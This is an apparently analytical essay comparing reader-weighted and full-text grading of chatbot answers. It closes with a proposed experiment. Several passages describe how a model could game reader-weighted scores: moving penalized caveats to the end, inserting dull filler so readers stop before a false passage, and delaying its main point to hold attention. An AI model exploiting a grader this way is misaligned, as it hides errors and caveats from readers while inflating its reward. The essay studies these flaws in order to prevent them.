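Reader-weighted grading has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes late errors lightly. If a false statement lowers the score by 4 points in the first passage, it lowers it by only 1.2 in the fifth, where 30% of readers see it. Removing the later error still raises the score, but by less than a third as much, so training would do less to correct errors near the end.

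An error does less harm on average if fewer people read it, which is one argument for the discount. But 30% of a million readers is still 300,000 people, and those who read to the end may rely on the answer most. Chang and colleagues, who built the IFLLM dataset, suggest that reading data could improve factuality scores by giving more weight to the parts users pay attention to. Such a score would find the errors that mislead the most people. If it were used to train a model, it would also reward accuracy less further down the answer.

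If the checklist gives points for a useful caveat, moving the caveat to the end loses some of those points under reader-weighted grading but none under full-text grading. Reader-weighted grading therefore discourages putting caveats at the end, unless the grader penalizes them. For example, an AI judge might mark down "this plan has no refunds" as unhelpful, and the model could then reduce the penalty by putting that sentence last.

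Fitting the curve to each answer lets a model cheat in another way, by writing dull text that makes readers stop before they reach a fault. In an invented example, an answer has four correct passages worth 4, 2, 1 and 1 points, followed by a false one worth −4. When the model replaces the fourth passage with dull filler worth nothing, the share of readers who reach the false passage falls from 30% to 10%.

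| Way of scoring | Original answer | With dull filler |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Reader-weighted, fixed curve | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Reader-weighted, curve fitted to each answer | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Fitted curve, but errors count in full | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The filler makes the answer worse, but the fitted curve raises its score. A fixed curve prevents this. So does counting errors in full wherever they appear, which the earlier analysis of misuse recommended for dangerous content.

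Counting errors in full but reducing credit for facts that few readers see discourages models from adding those facts when they are unsure. Suppose a fact earns 1 point if true and loses 4 if false. Under full-text grading, adding it raises the expected score when the model is more than 80% sure. If only 30% of readers will see the fact, and the credit falls to 0.3 points while the penalty stays at 4, the model must be more than 93% sure. Models would probably write shorter answers with fewer guesses near the end. Many users would welcome that, but a researcher who wanted every lead, including the doubtful ones, would miss some.

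People also use some answers in full, such as when they save them, forward them to colleagues or paste them into documents, and other AI systems read every word. If a fifth of uses involve the whole text and the rest follow the reading curve, a passage that 30% of readers reach should have a weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. An evaluator would need to know how often answers are used in full to set this weight. If an answer goes straight to another program, every passage should have a weight of 100%.

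The hardest objection to answer is that measured reading habits may be a response to bad writing. If chatbots usually end with padding, people learn to skip the ending. A curve measured on those people gives endings little weight, so developers have little reason to improve them, and people keep skipping them. A fixed curve has the same problem if it is based on how people read the same padded answers. The evaluator could measure reading on well-edited answers instead, though people may take a while to stop skipping endings.

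Publishing both scores side by side helps with most of these problems. An answer with a high full-text score and a low reader-weighted score needs reordering, while one with a low full-text score needs better content. Errors hidden at the end still lower the full-text score. Publishing both keeps people who read the results from being misled, but training needs a single reward. For that, it is probably safest to weight useful facts by a fixed curve of how far people read and to count errors in full wherever they appear.

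### Why a length penalty is not enough

Evaluators already have a simpler way to discourage long-winded answers, which is to penalize length. This is useful because automatic graders tend to favour long answers. Chang and colleagues cite two 2024 papers on this tendency, one of which offers a length-corrected version of a popular benchmark.

A length penalty doesn't depend on the order of the passages. If the penalty is half a point per passage, the three mould answers all score 7.5, although one of them puts the method last. Adding a useless paragraph to the best of the three lowers its score to 7.0, whether the paragraph comes first or last. Under reader-weighted grading, a useless opening lowers the score, as in the earlier example, but a useless ending goes unread and leaves the score at 7.2.

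That last result shows a gap in reader-weighted grading, since padding at the end doesn't lower the grade even though it wastes the time of anyone who reads it. The two corrections catch different faults, so an evaluator could use both, along with a small penalty for length.

IFLLM offers some evidence that shortening answers is not what improves them. Before the preference training, the small models' answers averaged 228.6 in length. Training on mouse data reduced this to 202.5 and training on gaze data to 203.5, but the AI judge's score rose about three times as much with mouse data, so something other than brevity must explain most of the difference. In the small human check of the version that used both signals, workers rated the new answers significantly more relevant and slightly less informative, though the difference in informativeness could be due to chance.

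Surveys of what users want are less helpful. *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (Esposito, 2025) reports that 47% of participants preferred a 113-word answer to four longer ones. But Esposito founded the company whose product wrote the winning answer, only estimates the number of participants, at 10,000, and analyzes just one question in detail. Preference also did not follow length closely, since a 237-word answer got 21% of the votes and a 195-word answer got 15%.

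### Three proposals for dealing with unread text

De Langis and colleagues, who made PreferRead, want raters to finish reading, so they suggest asking comprehension questions about the endings of answers. This would help raters notice late errors, but it would also make them less like users, who aren't tested on what they read. The method is better for judging whether an answer is correct than whether it works for someone in a hurry.

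Chang and colleagues prefer to learn from how users already read. They note that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and that asking for ratings too often can annoy people, while everyone who uses a mouse produces movement data. But their method requires users to read new answers in every round of training before the system can learn from them. Chang and colleagues also warn that the method could encourage companies to track people without consent.

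Treating attention as approval is also risky because a model trained to keep people reading might learn to delay the main point instead of writing better answers. In IFLLM, the link between reading further and liking an answer levelled off for people who read very little or a great deal.

Usability specialists, including Jakob Nielsen's firm, have long advised web writers to put the conclusion first, a structure journalists call an inverted pyramid. *Users Query Like Search*, a digest of advice on website chatbots, recommends a "truncated pyramid". The chatbot gives only the exact answer and any caveats needed to make it accurate, then offers the context and unusual cases as follow-up questions. In one example, someone who asked an Olympics chatbot who had done a flip wanted only the name, but also got the skater's scores and background.

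This advice rests on a small study. *Site Chatbots* reports that nine participants tried eight chatbots between them. They soon began typing short phrases, as they would in a search box, which suggests they wanted quick answers. People asking for help with a legal problem or a difficult essay may want something else.

If the truncated pyramid works, the choice of grading method matters less, because nearly everyone finishes a two-sentence answer and the two scores almost agree. The difficulty is then deciding what the chatbot should leave out, since a caveat behind a follow-up question reaches only the people who ask. The advice to include the caveats needed for accuracy in the first two sentences is sound, but the writer still has to decide which ones those are.

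The proposals are compatible. A developer could write short answers with the essentials first, use reading data to find out which parts people miss, and pay raters to check every sentence for errors. Checking every sentence matters most if the developer also trains on reading data, since careful raters would catch errors late in an answer that such training leaves in place.

### An experiment that could compare the two grades

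The most direct test would reorder each answer without changing its content. Full-text grading would predict no difference in what people learn, while reader-weighted grading would predict a difference of a particular size.

1. **Write the answers.** Editors prepare two or more versions of each answer, with the same facts and about the same length. The key fact and the main caveat come early in some versions and late in others. The editors adjust linking words so that every version reads naturally.
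2. **Grade them in advance.** The researchers publish both scores for every version before anyone takes part. The reading curve comes from a separate group of people, so that it cannot be tuned to the results.
3. **Let people read normally.** Participants get a task, such as choosing a train or a cleaning product, and a random version of the answer on their own phone or computer. The text streams as it would in a chatbot. Nobody tells them to read carefully, and they can leave the answer whenever they like.
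4. **Test choice, then understanding.** Participants make their choice first. The answer then disappears, and they answer questions about the key fact, the caveat and a minor detail.

Two more groups would help explain the results. One would do the tasks without seeing any answer, which would show how much people already knew. The second would have to read to the end and pass a short check before choosing. If order matters in the main group but not in the second group, unread text is the likely cause. If order matters equally in both, people probably give more weight to what they read first, and a reading curve would be the wrong correction.

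A small bonus for a good choice, like the 10 cents per correct answer in ChatBench, gives people a reason to care about the result, but it may make them read further than they would at home. To check for this, half the participants could do the tasks without a bonus. Testing real hazards would be unethical, so the caveats should concern money or time. Results about those may not apply to safety warnings.

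The experiment could be fairly small. If 80% of people make the right choice with one version and 70% with the other, about 290 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate that Bean and colleagues paid, 580 participants would cost about £1,300. Each person could also do several tasks, with a new random order each time, which would cover more kinds of question for little extra money.

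A second stage could test the worry about buried errors. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on full-text scores, a second on reader-weighted scores, and a third on reader-weighted scores that count errors in full, then have people check every sentence the models write. If the second model makes more mistakes near the end of its answers than the other two, the discount for late text has made it less accurate there.
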